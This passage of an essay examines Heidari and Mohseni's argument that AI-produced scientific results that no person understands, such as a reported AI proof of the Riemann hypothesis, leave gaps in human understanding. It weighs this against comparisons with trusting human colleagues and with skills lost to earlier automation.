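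A democratic decision takes time, which people lack in an emergency. If a new virus were killing 1,000 people a day, ten days of deliberation that delayed a vaccine by ten days could lead to 10,000 deaths. A legislature could avoid most of this delay by agreeing on rules before an emergency. The requirement that the stakes be exceptional is harder to defend. A common cancer kills people every year without causing an emergency, and its victims lose as much from a delayed cure as the victims of a new virus. Heidari and Mohseni concede that their replies don't remove the delay, since money spent on explaining treatments that already work can't go towards finding new ones. They think understanding is worth some delay, but they don't say how many years would be too many.

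### Trusting other people and trusting machines

Scientists have always relied on results they couldn't explain. A biologist trusts a statistician, who in turn trusts the engineers behind her computer. In Binz, Alaniz and colleagues' *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023), a group led by Eric Schulz argues that working with a language model isn't fundamentally different from working with a research assistant or a doctoral student. Models and people can both do excellent work, but they also make mistakes, so the scientist has to check the work and take responsibility for it.

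Heidari and Mohseni argue that when a biologist trusts a statistician, someone in the scientific community still understands the statistics. Others can question the statistician, dispute her claims and hold her to account. But if no person understands an AI system's result, the community has a gap in its understanding, however reliable the system is.

This reply identifies a real difference between two of the November proofs. Aaronson relied on specialists for the proof of his conjecture and can ask them questions, but nobody can yet do the same for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison with a research assistant also depends on the scientist being able to check the assistant's work, and nobody can do that by reading 17 million lines of code.

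But people may be able to question an AI system. Moshkovitz asked Astra about the Unique Games proof and got a useful answer. A system that explains each step as often as a student needs may teach better than a busy professor. Heidari and Mohseni can agree with this, since they accept that people can gain real understanding with AI's help, but they argue that a person has to understand by the end of the explanation. They also note that the community can't hold current AI systems accountable for their claims, as it can a professor, though they accept that this might change.

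### Whether understanding is always being lost

Scientists also forget things their predecessors knew. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do their software's statistical calculations by hand. Science has survived these gaps in understanding, so it may survive AI as well.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that in earlier cases the understanding usually passed to somebody else. When researchers stopped doing calculations by hand, for example, statisticians and programmers still knew how the calculations worked. But AI can take over a task without anyone acquiring the understanding that people used to need for it. Another difference is that older tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do a whole piece of research, including the criticism that would otherwise reveal its errors.

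The claim depends heavily on the word "usually", and they offer no figures for it. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after years of using an automated program show that a workplace can lose a skill without AI. Somebody outside the company presumably still knew how to do those tasks, but the accountants wouldn't have known to ask if they hadn't realised what they had forgotten. So AI may make an old problem worse instead of creating a new one.

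The mathematical cases also differ from forgetting because nobody could explain why the Riemann hypothesis was true before November 2026, so the AI proof took no understanding away. Mathematicians have more results that they can't explain, and some that they now can, including the faster way to multiply matrices. The share of known results that people understand can fall while the total amount they understand keeps growing. It would be a loss if students stopped learning number theory because AI could do it for them, since somebody will need to know it well to work out what is in those 60,000 pages.
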